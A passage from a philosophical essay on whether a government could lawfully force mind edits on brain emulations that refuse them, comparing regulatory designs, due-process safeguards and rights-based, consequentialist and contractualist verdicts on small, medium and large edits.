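Licensing would require officials to approve anyone who creates an emulation, but interest groups could influence who gets a licence. Inspectors could look for mistreatment, as child protection services do, but he cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and investigations on children's wellbeing. Ethics boards could review research on emulations, but there is little solid evidence on how well such boards protect people. He also doubts that voters would correct a bad regulator, because most know little about even basic policy.

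People would have an especially strong motive to influence a regulator who chose alterations. If copies were to be made warier, for example, employers would want them to be more obedient too, and could lobby for an edit that did both. A single official under their influence could change a million minds. Dividing the power would also limit the spread of technical errors, because a single office using a single editing procedure could leave the same flaw in everyone it altered.

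Chomanski prefers competition, in which several independent laboratories could design edits and each copy could choose among them or move to a country with no mandate. But the laboratories would compete to please copies, and many of the people at risk are patients and townspeople who aren't their customers. A country that attracted everyone who refused could also end up with a very large block of vulnerable people. Some common rules therefore seem unavoidable, such as a limit on the number of unaltered copies in a power company, but the body that sets those rules shouldn't also design the edits or hear appeals.

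If a law did override refusals, Harper's case suggests the minimum protections for each copy. He had at least 24 hours' notice, a hearing before three people who weren't currently treating him, an adviser who understood psychiatry, an appeal and regular reviews. The reviews made sense because doctors could stop giving him the drugs. Engineers can't simply stop an edit once it's made, so a copy would need a more demanding hearing first, held by a court rather than a committee that includes an official of the institution that wants to alter her.

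### Verdicts on small, medium and large edits

How much this matters depends on the size of the edit and the moral theory we apply. The table assumes that volunteers have already tested the edit and that the copy still refuses.

| Edit | Rights-based view | Consequentialist view | Contractualist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nobody can notice | Allowed if it works | Allowed if it works | Allowed if it works |
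| Shift in taste or mood | Penalties might be allowed, but force only as a last resort | Allowed if it does more good than any milder means | Not allowed if moving her to other work would protect outsiders |
| Change to values or memories | Forbidden for values, and very hard to justify for memories | Allowed only to prevent a very large and well-proven danger | Not allowed if any milder means would protect outsiders |

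All three views could accept an unnoticeable edit if it worked. A strict defender of rights might still call it a trespass on the copy's file, but it would be easier to justify than taking a blood sample. However, an unnoticeable edit probably wouldn't work.

The views differ most about medium edits. A consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, might use the earlier figure of a 10% chance that an attack destroys every copy with the old weakness. Successfully altering one more refuser then saves a tenth of a life on average, or 10,000 lives if the law alters 100,000 refusers. But the lives saved are the refusers' own. Each refuser knows the odds and prefers to keep her mind as it is, and she can probably judge better than the regulator what that is worth to her. The consequentialist case for overriding her therefore depends largely on protecting other people, and moving her to other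 work may do that with less harm.

For contractualists, the pilot's complaint about losing some of her cheerfulness or trust is much stronger than any other copy's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk, however many copies face that risk. A patient who might die if an attacker took over his surgeon has a stronger complaint than the pilot, but he can ask only for a safe surgeon, and the hospital can provide one without altering anybody against her will. It makes little difference here whether we judge risks before or after we know who suffers, because the pilot objects to the edit's intended effect as well as to the chance that it goes wrong.

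Defenders of rights would reach a similar result for medium edits by asking whether the government had tried every milder measure. They might accept a modest fine or a change of job, as in the vaccination cases. They would accept a forced edit only in an emergency where nothing else could work in time. Such an emergency is hard to think of, because pausing a vulnerable copy would be faster than editing her, and she could wake up unaltered after the danger had passed if the government kept its promise to restart her.

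That possibility also weakens the case for large edits, which consequentialists might otherwise accept if an attack threatened millions of people. Editing her values is especially risky because it is the kind of edit most likely to create a new weakness, so even a consequentialist should hesitate to impose it. Defenders of rights hold that no emergency allows a government to replace a person's convictions. It is less clear that this ban covers deleting a memory, but a government would still have to explain why it had to delete her memory of her brother's death instead of warning her that a blackmailer knew about the death.
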